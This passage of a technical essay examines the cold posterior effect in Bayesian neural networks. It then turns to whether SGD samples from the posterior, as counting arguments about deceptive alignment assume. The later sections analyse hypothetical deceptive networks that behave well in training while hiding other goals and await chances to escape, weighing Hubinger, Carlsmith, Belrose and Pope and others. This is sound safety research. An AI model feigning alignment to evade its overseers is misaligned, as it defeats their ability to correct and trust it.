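| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Without augmentation, cooling made predictions worse. With batch normalisation, augmentation added only half a percentage point of accuracy at T = 1 but almost six points at T = 0.1.

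A plausible reason is that the usual augmented loss undercounts the data. There are 81 possible shifts and two orientations, so each image has 162 versions, and the loss gives each version a weight of 1/162. If the versions were all independent examples, each should have full weight, which corresponds to T = 1/162, or about 0.006. If they added no information, T = 1 would be right. The right temperature is presumably in between. Izmailov and colleagues therefore think that lowering the temperature may be reasonable with augmented data. Noci and colleagues agree that augmentation adds less information than the number of versions suggests, and they consider a proper Bayesian treatment an open problem.

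Izmailov and colleagues also ran HMC on the film reviews, which involve no augmentation, at six temperatures from 0.03 to 10. T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood, although colder posteriors were slightly better calibrated. This contradicts Wenzel and colleagues, who had found a cold posterior effect on the same task. When Izmailov and colleagues ran Wenzel's code with its default settings, they got 85.5 per cent accuracy at T = 1, several points more than Wenzel's team had reported. The film reviews are therefore weak evidence that the effect occurs without augmentation.

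Wenzel and colleagues had already tested an image classifier without augmentation or batch normalisation. Accuracy was 87.8 per cent at T ≈ 0.02 and 87.1 per cent at T = 1, with practically equal cross-entropy. They called the result slightly inconclusive, whereas Izmailov and colleagues read it as a case where the cold posterior effect disappears. Izmailov and colleagues' reading seems to fit the numbers better, since the gap is 0.7 points, compared with about four originally.

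However, augmentation can't fully explain the cold posterior effect. Nabarro and colleagues (2022) treated augmentation in a principled Bayesian way and still found the effect, according to *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026).

The effect also appears in reinforcement learning without augmentation. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) studied deep Q-learning, where a network learns to predict the future reward of each action. They tuned their Bayesian agent at T = 1 on one simple video game, then tested it on four games at temperatures from 0 to 1. Colder agents did better, even on the game used for tuning. This is surprising because an agent that underestimates its uncertainty should explore too little.

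### Curated labels

Image collections leave out ambiguous pictures. The people who labelled CIFAR-10, for example, had instructions to reject an image if it contained two equally prominent objects. Aitchison (2021) built a theory of the cold posterior effect on this practice, which Noci and colleagues describe and test. In the theory, S people label each image independently, and the image enters the dataset only if they all agree. The likelihood of an agreed label is then

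p(y|x, w)^S

which is the ordinary likelihood tempered at T = 1/S.

Suppose a network gives a picture a 0.9 probability of being a cat and 0.1 of being a dog. If three labellers answer independently with those probabilities, they all say "cat" 72.9 per cent of the time and "dog" 0.1 per cent of the time. When they agree, the label is therefore "cat" 99.9 per cent of the time. This makes an agreed label much stronger evidence than one labeller's opinion, but an analysis at T = 1 treats them the same.

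Noci and colleagues found several problems with this explanation. CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house-number images, are both curated, yet neither showed a cold posterior effect without augmentation. The theory also implies that training on a random subset of the images should not change the best temperature, but it did.

They then curated data artificially, using copies of a trained network as labellers. Curating only the training set had no effect, but curating both the training and test sets did. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from how predictions are scored. Confident predictions score better on a test set without ambiguous images, and cooling makes predictions more confident.

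### Wrong assumptions about label noise

Curation is a special case of a broader problem, in which the model assumes that labels are noisier than they are. The effect of cooling is easiest to see in regression. With Gaussian noise of variance σ², the tempered likelihood is proportional to

exp(−(y − f(x))² / 2σ²T)

This is the likelihood for noise of variance σ²T. If the true noise variance is 0.01 and the statistician assumed 1, cooling the likelihood to T = 0.01 corrects the mistake exactly.

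Noci and colleagues report that Adlam and colleagues (2020) used Gaussian processes to show that overestimated noise can produce a cold posterior effect. In regression, a Gaussian process's posterior has an exact formula, so a poor sampler can't be the cause. Adlam and colleagues also found the effect in classification with the NNGP, the infinite-width limit used in the counting experiments. Cheng and colleagues list *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) among the works that attribute the effect to a wrong likelihood.

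This mistake is easy to make in reinforcement learning. Van der Vaart and colleagues note that researchers usually model the errors in a Bayesian agent's reward predictions as Gaussian. In a game with no randomness, a perfect player's predictions would have no random errors. Statistical tests on trained agents rejected the Gaussian assumption in many games.

The correction is more complicated for classification. Two members of the HMC team had claimed that a cold posterior is the ordinary posterior of a model with a different likelihood. Wenzel and colleagues show that this derivation skips a step, because class probabilities raised to a power no longer sum to one. At T = 1/2, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01, which leaves 0.18 unassigned. Assigning the missing 0.18 to an extra outcome restores the sum, but Wenzel and colleagues reject this as un-Bayesian because we know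 that the extra outcome never occurs. Under the curation theory, though, the extra outcome represents two labellers disagreeing and throwing the image away.

### Poor priors

Cooling might instead compensate for a prior that favours the wrong functions. When Wenzel and colleagues drew random ResNet-20 networks from their prior, a typical network assigned nearly all real images to the same few classes, which few people would consider a sensible belief about image classifiers. But neither changing the prior's variance nor scaling it to the size of each layer removed the effect.

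Noci and colleagues tested the prior more neatly, by varying the amount of training data. The log-likelihood is a sum over n training examples, while the log-prior appears in U only once, so a bad prior should hurt predictions more when n is small. They trained without augmentation on random subsets of 4,096 to 32,768 images from the house numbers dataset. They found no cold posterior effect on the full dataset, but it appeared on the subsets and grew stronger as they got smaller. This fits the results with 50 digits in the previous section, where an HMC average at T = 1 did much worse than a trained network.

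They also tried a toy problem with two round clusters of points, for which the best boundary is a straight line. Cooling again helped most when there were few points, and the colder posterior gave simpler boundaries. So a prior can favour simpler functions than random choice would, as the counting experiments found, and still give a posterior whose boundaries are too complicated.

Better priors should then shrink the effect. Fortuin and colleagues (2022) tested this with a stochastic-gradient sampler. According to Noci and colleagues' summary, heavy-tailed priors improved predictions and reduced the effect in fully connected networks. In convolutional networks, these priors could remove the effect but improved performance less. Priors that correlate neighbouring weights improved convolutional networks without reducing the effect, so a better prior doesn't always bring the best temperature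 closer to 1. In deep Q-learning, van der Vaart and colleagues found that the distribution of trained weights had heavier tails than a Gaussian, and that a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails, led to better agents.

Experiments with HMC weaken the case that the shape of the prior explains why colder posteriors often predict better. On the film reviews, Izmailov and colleagues got an accuracy of 86.6 per cent with a Gaussian prior, 86.3 per cent with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9 per cent with a heavier-tailed logistic prior.

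Noci and colleagues produced a cold posterior effect with data augmentation alone, with artificial curation alone, and with small subsets of the training data alone. They conclude that the effect probably has several causes in practice and that nobody should expect a simple fix. Their experiments support this conclusion well, although the subset experiment is only indirect evidence that the prior is a cause.

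### Underfitting

Yijie Zhang (2024) argues in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* that a wrong prior or likelihood produces a cold posterior effect only if the resulting posterior underfits, meaning that it fits the data less closely than it should.

Part of the logic is easy to verify. Write E(w) = −log p(S|w) for the total training loss and β for 1/T, and temper only the likelihood. The average of E over the tempered posterior then changes with β as

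d⟨E⟩/dβ = −Var(E)

A variance is never negative, so cooling never raises the average training loss. If cooling also lowers the test loss, the posterior at T = 1 could have predicted better by fitting the training data more closely.

The theory of the learning coefficient λ is consistent with this. Posterior samples in a valley have an average excess loss of about λT/n at temperature T, so cooling from T = 1 to T = 0.1 removes about nine tenths of it. Overestimating the noise or undercounting augmented images leaves too much of this excess. The excess also shrinks as n grows, which may explain a result cited by van der Vaart and colleagues and proved under certain conditions, that temperature stops affecting predictions in large samples.

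A wrong model can also make the posterior overfit. Noci and colleagues describe earlier work on regression in which the model assumed equal noise everywhere although the real noise varied. The posterior overfitted, and temperatures above 1 helped. This supports Zhang's claim that a wrong model isn't enough to make cooling useful. But underfitting is more a description of the problem than its cause, since one still has to find out why the posterior underfits.

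Zhang also argues that tempered posteriors are legitimate Bayesian posteriors for a different likelihood and prior. This seems to conflict with Wenzel and colleagues' objection, but simple algebra reconciles them. Let Z(x, w) be the sum of p(y|x, w)^(1/T) over all classes. Then

p(y|x, w)^(1/T) = [p(y|x, w)^(1/T) / Z(x, w)] × Z(x, w)

The bracketed term sums to one over the labels, so it is a proper likelihood. The factor Z doesn't depend on the observed label, so we can treat it as part of the prior if we accept a prior that depends on the training images. At T = 1/2, Z is 0.82 for a network that gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but only 0.5 for a network that splits its probability evenly between them. Cooling therefore adds a prior preference for networks that are confident on the training images, regardless of which label they predict.

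### Inaccurate inference

Noci and colleagues reject the conclusion that Wenzel and colleagues' sampler caused the effect, though the HMC results might suggest it. Their reason is that the same sampler shows no effect on the same kind of network when data augmentation is off. Together with the exact results for Gaussian processes, this shows that the effect doesn't require inaccurate inference.

Errors from approximate inference can be enough to make colder posteriors predict better. Mean-field variational inference fits a Gaussian that treats all weights as independent. Odgers and colleagues (2026) showed that this can overestimate the variance of predictions while underestimating the variance of the weights, and that cooling can compensate, as Cheng and colleagues report.

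Both errors can occur at once in a small example. Let k weights have independent standard Gaussian priors, and let the data determine only their sum, with a noise variance of 0.01. In the exact posterior, each weight can vary a lot if the others offset it, and the sum has variance k/(1 + 100k). The best mean-field fit can't represent this offsetting. It gives each weight a variance of 1/101, so their sum has variance k/101. For k = 100, the exact variance of each weight is about 0.99 and the fitted one is about 0.01, yet the fitted variance of the sum is about 99 times the exact one. Cooling to T ≈ 0.01 corrects the variance of the sum but makes the fitted weights vary even less.

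Cheng and colleagues compared inference methods and priors directly. They used convolutional networks on handwritten digits and clothing images, and the larger ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, all without augmentation. They tested seven methods:

- two mean-field variational methods;
- a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around a single trained network;
- two particle methods, which train several networks together and push their weights apart;
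- versions of the two particle methods that push the networks' outputs apart instead.

They combined these with Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors and with temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷, leaving out combinations where the Laplace approximation could not handle the prior. They cooled the whole posterior and ran each combination with three random seeds.

The choice of prior mattered much less than the choice of method. For a given method and dataset, the accuracy curves for different priors largely overlapped. Mean-field methods showed a strong cold posterior effect and had the lowest accuracy even at their best temperatures. The Laplace approximation gave mixed results. Particle methods that separate weights were nearly insensitive to temperature, and those that separate outputs were slightly sensitive. The particle methods often matched or beat SGD.

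This doesn't refute Fortuin and colleagues, who found that priors mattered when they used a sampler. Cheng and colleagues fixed the settings of each prior, tried few training settings, and chose among them by validation accuracy. They caution against concluding that priors are unimportant.

The weight-separating methods show no cold posterior effect, but their flat curves may provide little evidence about the posterior at T = 1. Cooling strengthens the pull towards high posterior density but not the push between networks. If strengthening the pull by a factor of ten million hardly changes the results, the push probably had little effect to begin with. These methods would then resemble an ordinary deep ensemble at every temperature.

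### What cooling does to two basins

Studies of the cold posterior effect measure how well averaged predictions do on test data, not how often each function occurs, which is what the hypothesis about SGD concerns. Cooling can change those frequencies enormously while barely changing the accuracy of the averaged predictions.

Suppose the posterior has two basins, A and B, with learning coefficients of 5 and 10. A is the more degenerate of the two, so its volume shrinks more slowly as the permitted excess loss falls. If a basin's lowest energy is U₀, its total weight at temperature T is roughly

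c T^λ exp(−U₀/T)

where c doesn't depend on T. When the two lowest energies are equal, the exponentials cancel, and the odds of A against B are proportional to T^(5−10) = T⁻⁵. Cooling from T = 1 to T = 0.01 multiplies these odds by 10¹⁰. If both basins contain networks with the same test accuracy, that shift would be invisible in a plot of accuracy against temperature.

If B's lowest energy is now lower by 1, the mean loss differs by only 0.00002, given 50,000 training examples and equal prior densities. The table shows how cooling changes the odds of A against B in this case, relative to their value at T = 1.

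| Temperature | Factor from volume | Factor from energy | Combined change in the odds of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 3,125 | 0.018 | 57 |
| 0.1 | 10⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 12 |
| 0.05 | 3.2 × 10⁶ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.018 |
| 0.01 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁻⁴³ | 10⁻³³ |

Moderate cooling favours the more degenerate basin, but further cooling favours whichever basin has the lower minimum, because the energy difference divided by T grows much faster than the logarithm of 1/T as T falls. A cold posterior therefore doesn't consistently favour degenerate solutions, and the temperature at which the favoured basin changes depends on tiny differences in loss.

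### SGD as a cold posterior

Several results suggest that SGD resembles sampling from a cold posterior. In Wenzel and colleagues' experiment, a single SGD network predicted better than the average of 27 samples at T = 1. Averaging usually improves predictions, so typical SGD networks were almost certainly not draws from the T = 1 posterior. The comparison is imperfect because the SGD baseline had a weight penalty at least 100 times as strong as the sampler's prior implies. But Izmailov and colleagues found a similar pattern on digits with added noise, where HMC at T = 10⁻³ was about as robust as SGD and HMC at T = 1 was much less so.

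Wenzel and colleagues also trained a network with SGD, ran the sampler from there for 500 passes, and then returned to SGD. The network recovered its normal SGD accuracy. We would expect this if the sampler at T = 1 stays well above the floor of a valley and SGD descends to it. The experiment doesn't show whether SGD ends up in each valley as often as samples from a cold posterior would.

SGD acts like a cold posterior in the limited sense that trained networks have low training loss, lie near the bottom of their loss valleys, and individually predict better than posterior samples at T = 1.

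Taken literally, the phrase means that for some temperature T, SGD finds each function with the probability that the tempered posterior gives it. Matching a single quantity, such as accuracy or training loss, is weak evidence for this, because adjusting T can often produce a match. A real test would choose T using one quantity and then check another, such as how often SGD finds each function.

The literal version is hard to reconcile with the diversity of trained networks. As T approaches zero, the posterior concentrates on the most probable weights, so runs should increasingly end at the same function, apart from ties. But in the HMC study, averaging 50 SGD networks raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about five percentage points, which is possible only if the networks make different mistakes. A likely explanation is that each run goes to the bottom of a valley, as it would at a very low temperature,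 but its random start largely determines which valley it reaches. A single temperature may not describe both the choice of valley and the position within it. SGD's noise is also unequal, so its effective temperature differs between directions even within one valley.

Temperature also cannot explain the gap that Peleg and Hein found between SGD and guess and check. The 0-1 likelihood takes only the values 0 and 1, which stay the same when raised to any positive power. In their comparison with weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the prior does not change either, because its density is constant. The posterior is therefore the same at every temperature, and cooling it cannot raise its accuracy from 83 per cent to the 96 per cent that SGD reached. For cooling to close the gap, one would first have to use a different posterior that rewards confidence.

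If we know only that SGD samples from a colder posterior, we can't tell whether it produces a rare function more or less often than the posterior at T = 1 would. If the function belongs to basin A in the table, a posterior at T = 0.2 would produce it up to 57 times as often as one at T = 1, but a posterior at T = 0.01 would almost never produce it.

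## What the gaps mean for arguments about deceptive networks

A deceptive network and an honest one can give the same outputs throughout training, so the training data cannot determine which of them developers get. Selection arguments try to predict the outcome from how much weight each kind holds among the networks that fit. They combine three premises:

1. Equal fit: deceptive and honest networks can fit the training data equally well.
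2. Sampling: training picks among the networks that fit roughly in proportion to their prior weight.
3. Deceptive weight: deceptive networks hold much of that weight.

If all three are true, training has a substantial chance of producing a deceptive network. Let D be the set of deceptive functions that fit the data and H the set of honest ones. Bayes' rule gives

P_B(D|S) / P_B(H|S) = [P(D) / P(H)] × [P(S|D) / P(S|H)]

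If deceptive and honest networks fit the training data equally well, the last factor is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. If SGD also samples from the posterior, the odds that a training run ends at a deceptive network rather than an honest one are about equal to the prior odds.

How closely honest and deceptive networks must match in fit depends on the likelihood. Under the 0-1 likelihood, both only have to avoid errors. Under the softmax likelihood, tiny differences in loss add up across examples. If honesty lowers the average loss by 0.0001 over ten million examples, the likelihoods differ by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴. Even a very small effect of deception on training performance could therefore outweigh a large difference in prior weight.

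The sampling premise favours neither side. Someone who believes that honest networks hold 99.9 per cent of the posterior probability can use the premise to conclude that training will rarely produce a deceptive one.

### Who relies on the sampling premise

Xu (2020), in *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?*, starts with a random network that competently pursues the training objective. It might do so because the objective is its own goal, because its goal is to learn what the objective is and follow it, or because pretending to share the objective helps it reach some unrelated goal later. Only a few goals lead to good behaviour in the first two ways, but a great many make deception useful. Xu concludes that a random network of this kind would probably be deceptive.

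Xu treats this as a default and does not claim that SGD picks at random. Xu argues separately that SGD itself favours deception. Once a network's goal agrees with the training objective in 99 per cent of cases, improving the goal further helps little. Learning about the world keeps helping, and the network eventually learns about the training process, which makes deception possible. In Xu's toy example, with invented learning curves, the network becomes able to deceive at step 125, long before its goal is aligned. This argument concerns the path of training, so it could hold even if the sampling premise is false.

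Hubinger relies on the sampling premise more directly in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the edited transcript of a talk. The talk considers a "high path dependence" scenario, in which training runs can end at very different networks because of what happened along the way, and a "low path dependence" scenario, in which similar runs converge on essentially the same simple solution. For the second scenario, Hubinger cites the work of Mingard and colleagues as evidence that gradient descent finds a given network about as often as one would get it by drawing networks at random and keeping only those that perform well.

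The experiments don't fully support that summary. Hubinger describes a comparison of final weights, but Mingard and colleagues compared functions, which they identified by the labels on a small test set. They also answer the question in their title with "Well, almost." *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a forum summary, also omits the "almost" when it describes the work as an argument that training selects functions in proportion to their volume.

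Low path dependence and posterior sampling are also different claims. If the posterior gives two functions 50 per cent each, an exact sampler will produce different functions in different runs. Conversely, a training procedure that always ended at a function with 1 per cent of the posterior would have no path dependence but would sample the posterior very badly. Hubinger's other main example of low path dependence is grokking, where networks generalise long after they first fit the data. But most of the counting experiments stopped at the first perfect fit, so the two pieces of evidence concern different stages of training.

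Hubinger argues that deceptive networks hold more weight by treating a network as a model of the world, a method of planning and a goal. Every capable network needs the first two, so only the goals differ in complexity. An honest network must specify what its developers want, or a reliable way of finding out, while a deceptive one can have any simple long-term goal. Deception takes extra computation, because the network has to work out that it should behave as its developers want. Hubinger expects this to matter less than simplicity and concludes that deception is the default under both high and low path dependence. He considers low path dependence only slightly more likely.

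Carlsmith is more cautious and doubts that SGD is equally likely to select each individual model that performs well, even as an approximation, which is what the "strict counting argument" assumes. If a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still eat at a Mexican restaurant because he prefers the food. Carlsmith puts more trust in a "hazy counting argument," in which scheming deserves substantial weight because many kinds of goals could lead to it, unless there is a good reason to think that training avoids it. This version does not need the sampling premise, but it does not give a specific probability of scheming.

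Carlsmith also points out that large odds can be easy to overcome. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ deceptive goals for every honest one, and each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to offset the difference. Large training runs have many more steps than that. However, the halvings can come from the loss only if deception raises it. If both kinds of network have exactly the same loss, the halvings would have to come from an implicit bias of SGD.

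Carlsmith mentions the work of Mingard and colleagues when discussing simplicity but declines to assume that SGD selects models in proportion to their simplicity. That assumption matters a great deal for one of Carlsmith's estimates. If a network's world model contains 2⁵⁰ concepts that could serve as goals, 50 bits are enough to point to any of them, so a deceptive network's simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters, a negligible share of a trillion-parameter network.

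The importance of a 50-bit saving depends on whether training samples from a simplicity prior. If simplicity helps only by freeing parameters for other uses, the saving is negligible. But if training samples from a prior in which every extra bit halves a network's probability, the saving raises the simpler network's odds by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, which can be decisive.

Carlsmith also notes that if SGD selects strongly for simplicity and the path of training doesn't matter, it should produce a schemer with the simplest possible long-term goal. That goal might be to maximise hydrogen, even if the training tasks were all about collecting gold coins. Carlsmith is sceptical of this prediction, partly because he doubts that one can ignore the path.

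### Counting functions and counting weights

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks never generalise. They consider a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible input pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training data. By a rough calculation, only about one in 10^185,000,000 of these functions gets at least half of all the sums right. Someone who counted functions would therefore predict almost certain failure, but real networks do generalise on this task.

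This refutes the assumption that all functions have equal weight, but not the sampling premise, because the prior over functions is far from uniform. In the digit experiments, samples from the Bayesian posterior generalised slightly better than trained networks, even though almost all the functions that fitted the training data generalised badly.

Belrose and Pope also argue that the known biases of neural networks count against scheming. They say that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would be poorly suited to the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to require. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

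To the extent that these biases belong to the prior over functions, the sampling premise would support Belrose and Pope's conclusion. Honest networks would hold most of the weight, so training would select them. But the argument from smoothness is not very strong for capable networks. Adding the word "not" to a sentence can reverse the right answer, so any good language model must respond sharply to small changes in its input.

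Defenders of counting arguments reply that they meant to count the programs or weight settings that implement each function, not the functions themselves. One comment on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), an essay that makes a similar criticism, says that the people usually associated with these arguments do not endorse counting functions.

An example with computer files of exactly 1,000 bits shows why counting files, rather than functions, correctly predicts generalisation. Suppose a program that draws a straight line needs 50 bits and ignores the rest. Then 2⁹⁵⁰ files contain it. A program that memorises the training points might need 500 bits to store them, leaving 500 to determine its answers everywhere else. At most 2⁵⁰⁰ files contain such a program, although they may compute a huge number of different functions. A random file that fits the data is therefore at least 2⁴⁵⁰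 times as likely to contain the line as a memoriser.

In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argues that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin" for this reason. A shorter specification leaves more bits free, so more complete files contain it. The same reasoning can be applied to deception. Suppose an honest network must spend g bits on specifying its goal, while a deceptive one leaves those bits free but needs a extra bits for its reasoning about when to play along. The odds of deception against honesty are then

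2^(g − a)

If g is 30, deception is favoured by about a million to one when a is 10, but honesty is favoured by about a thousand to one when a is 40. Nobody has measured g or a in a real network.

Byrnes argues for taking the ability to plan and deceive as given, because the concern is about AI systems powerful enough to have it. That would make *a* small. Carlsmith thinks the reasoning involved in scheming could require additional parameters, which would make *a* larger. Carlsmith also suspects *g* is small, because both networks have to understand the training objective, and an honest one then only needs to point to that knowledge.

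A critic in the same discussion objects that training often produces the intended goal even when many other goals would fit the data. The example is a network that Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right edge of the level. The network learned to go right instead of looking for the coin, but moving the coin in a few per cent of the training episodes corrected this. Byrnes replies that such a network is far too simple to scheme. The experiment is good evidence that a small amount of varied data can rule out a simple wrong goal, but it does not test a network that would give the right answers on the varied data whatever its goal was.

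### What makes a draw random

This dispute stems from an older problem in probability, which *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates with Bertrand's paradox. The paradox concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the sides of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

- If one picks the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle, the answer is 1/3.
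- If one picks a random point on a radius and draws the chord perpendicular to it, the answer is 1/2.
- If one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the answer is 1/4.

"Random" has no definite meaning here until someone specifies how to draw the chord. According to the essay, the same is true of a random goal for an AI system. The same lack of knowledge can lead to very different probabilities, depending on how one describes the possibilities.

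If the sampling premise were true, nobody would need to decide whether to count goals, programs or behaviours. Developers choose the distribution of the starting weights, which gives every set of functions a definite prior probability, and training would preserve the relative probabilities of the functions that fit the training data.

A commenter on the essay proposes almost exactly this, starting from every possible setting of an enormous transformer's weights. Some settings would yield a superintelligent system, and the commenter expects only a vanishingly small share of those to be friendly. The essay's author agrees that this is a more reasonable starting point but offers a counterexample from biology. Perhaps only a tiny share of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs. Yet evolution produced such animals with legs,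 so selection can reliably favour traits that random sampling would almost never find.

The RNA example that Mingard and colleagues use shows the opposite outcome, since evolution finds RNA shapes roughly in proportion to how common they are among random sequences. Because biology provides examples of both outcomes, only studying training itself can show which one neural networks resemble.

### Short goals, large volumes and the single best network

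Even if training samples from the posterior, networks with short goals don't necessarily get more of its weight. *Simple versus short*, a forum post on Bayesian statistics, stresses that the posterior's simplicity bias is not just a bias towards short descriptions. For neural networks, the relevant measure of simplicity is the learning coefficient. Belrose says in a comment that she would be shocked if the simplicity bias of neural networks had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. The transformers with random weights almost never copy the first bit of a long input, even though that function has a very short description.

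Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, therefore state the problem in terms of the learning coefficient λ. They compare a simple, misaligned solution u with a complex, aligned solution v. If n is the number of training examples and L the average loss, the log odds of u against v are approximately

−n [L(u) − L(v)] + [λ(v) − λ(u)] ln n

The first term favours the aligned solution because its loss is lower, while the second favours the misaligned solution because its λ is lower. For example, if the losses differ by 0.001 and the values of λ by 1,000, the posterior favours the misaligned solution until there are about 17 million examples.

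This result is about the posterior, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues say explicitly that SGD does not necessarily find the weights that the posterior makes most probable. To apply the result to training, they consider the hypothesis that the kind of solution SGD finds changes over training much as the kind the posterior makes most probable changes when n increases. They cite transformers that moved from a simple general solution to a more complex specialised one as evidence that the two changes can be alike. This hypothesis is weaker than the premise that SGD samples from the posterior, and the evidence for it concerns the order of the stages.

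Deception would make the problem worse than their main example suggests. If a deceptive network fits the data as well as an honest one, the loss term is zero, and the odds change in proportion to n raised to the power λ(v) − λ(u). If deception has the lower coefficient, more data of the same kind make it more probable. With a difference of 2, a tenfold larger training set multiplies the odds of deception by 100. If honesty has the lower coefficient, more data reduce those odds instead. No one has measured which coefficient is lower for deceptive networks of the kind that worry Hubinger and Carlsmith.

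Some people, including one participant in an online discussion of Bayesian learning, argue that SGD is more like a search for the single most probable model (the MAP setting) than like sampling from the full posterior. On that view, the number of deceptive models does not matter, because training would produce a deceptive model if even one had a higher prior probability than every honest model.

The two views can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose there is one honest model with a prior weight of 4 and a million deceptive models with a weight of 1 each. Posterior sampling is 250,000 times more likely to produce a deceptive model than the honest one, but a perfect search for the most probable model (a MAP search) always finds the honest one. Hubinger estimates the weight of each class from its simplest member. This works for a MAP search, but it works for posterior sampling only if the simplest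 member accounts for a large enough share of its class's weight.

Trained networks lie near the bottom of their loss valleys, as the MAP view suggests, but separate runs differ more than a perfect search would allow. Neither the MAP view nor the posterior-sampling view is accurate enough to predict whether training would produce a single highly probable honest model or one of a million less probable deceptive ones.

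### How much distortion matters

To find out how accurate the sampling premise must be, write c(f) for the ratio between a function's probability under training and its posterior probability:

c(f) = P_SGD(f|S) / P_B(f|S)

This is the same factor that the argument about basins of attraction called r(f). One can define c for all deceptive or all honest functions in the same way, by dividing their total probability under training by their total posterior probability. Then

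log [P_SGD(D|S) / P_SGD(H|S)] = log [P_B(D|S) / P_B(H|S)] + log [c(D) / c(H)]

The last term is the correction that converts the posterior odds into the odds under training. It is zero whenever training changes the probability of both kinds of network by the same factor, for example by making both twice as likely as they are under the posterior and some third kind less likely.

The table shows how a hundredfold distortion in either direction changes two sets of posterior odds. The probabilities assume that every network is either deceptive or honest.

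| Posterior odds of deception | Probability with no distortion | Probability if SGD favours deception 100 to 1 | Probability if SGD favours honesty 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 9% | 91% | 0.1% |
| 1 to 10⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹¹ |

Selection arguments can hold even if SGD matches the posterior poorly, but only if the posterior odds are extremely lopsided. At odds of 1 to a billion, deception remains very unlikely with or without SGD's distortion, but at 1 to 10 the distortion determines whether deception is likely.

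A hundredfold distortion is plausible. For the common functions in the main digit experiment, the probabilities under training and the posterior typically agreed to within a factor of ten. If training produces one function ten times too often and another ten times too rarely, their odds are off by a factor of 100. In the experiments with noisy labels and with random drawing, the two methods sometimes differed considerably more in which networks they produced.

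Hubinger uses a similar scale when he asks how many "bits underwater" we are, meaning how strongly training favours deception by default. Each bit doubles the odds of deception. At 10 bits, deception is favoured by about 1,000 to one, and a thousandfold distortion towards honesty would make the odds even. At 10,000 bits, the odds are about 10³⁰¹⁰ to one, and no measured distortion between SGD and the posterior comes close to offsetting that. Hubinger says it is unclear where we are on this scale.

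We also can't assume that distortions stay small. A class's c is the average of c(f) over its functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, so one function with an unusually large c(f) can dominate it. Suppose SGD produces the functions that hold 99 per cent of the deceptive class's posterior probability as often as the posterior predicts, but produces those that hold the remaining 1 per cent ten thousand times as often as it predicts. Then c(D) is about 101. The counting experiments could not measure c(f) for functions with little posterior probability.

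The evidence about c also comes from small networks that fit fixed training sets perfectly. Language models usually see most of their pretraining text only once and never fit it perfectly, so these results may not carry over to them. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning, a network's own actions affect the data it trains on. There is therefore no fixed training set on which to condition the posterior.

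### Two networks that count as one function

A more basic limitation for this purpose is that the counting experiments identify a function by its labels on a set of ordinary test inputs. A deceptive network that behaves well on those inputs gives the same labels as an honest one, so the experiments would count both as the same function.

Suppose a function accounts for 80 per cent of both the posterior and the training runs. The invented figures below show how the two could still differ.

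| Networks with the same test labels | Posterior | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 79.9% | 40% |
| Deceptive | 0.1% | 40% |
| Total | 80% | 80% |

The function's own ratio c is exactly 1, but training produces the deceptive networks 400 times as often as the posterior does and the honest ones half as often. The odds of deception are therefore about 800 times higher under training than under the posterior. Nobody could detect this distortion, or the opposite one, from the test labels.

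Testing on a different kind of image would help more than adding test images of the same kind, which would not help at all, as a simple example in Hubinger's talk shows. A network trained to distinguish blue objects of one shape from red objects of another could learn to classify by colour or by shape. Both rules give the same answers on ordinary test images but different answers when the colours are swapped. Hubinger reports that networks consistently learn colour.

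Arguments about deceptive networks therefore depend on behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, where SGD and the posterior are known to differ. On corrupted images, for example, posterior averages from HMC often did much worse than trained networks. A close match on ordinary images is not enough evidence of a close match on unusual ones.

Differences between training runs are not enough to measure the distortion either. Hubinger cites experiments in which copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same data, sometimes generalised very differently to other tasks. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* includes such differences in its definition of path dependence. But samples from the posterior might vary just as much on those tasks. To estimate c, one would have to know how often each kind of behaviour occurs both in the posterior and after training.

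Volume estimates can, to some extent, compare different kinds of network that compute the same function, as they did for the poisoned image classifier. But they require an example of each kind to start from, and they do not measure how often SGD finds such networks.

### Which way the gap might push

None of these experiments measured c for deceptive networks, so any view about its direction is an inference from how SGD and the posterior differ in simpler cases.

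One difference suggests that SGD produces fewer accidental hidden behaviours than posterior sampling does. Weight decay shrinks weights that the training data never use, such as those connected to the pixels that were always black, while in posterior samples those weights keep random values. Bad behaviour that depended on unused weights would then be rarer after training than in the posterior.

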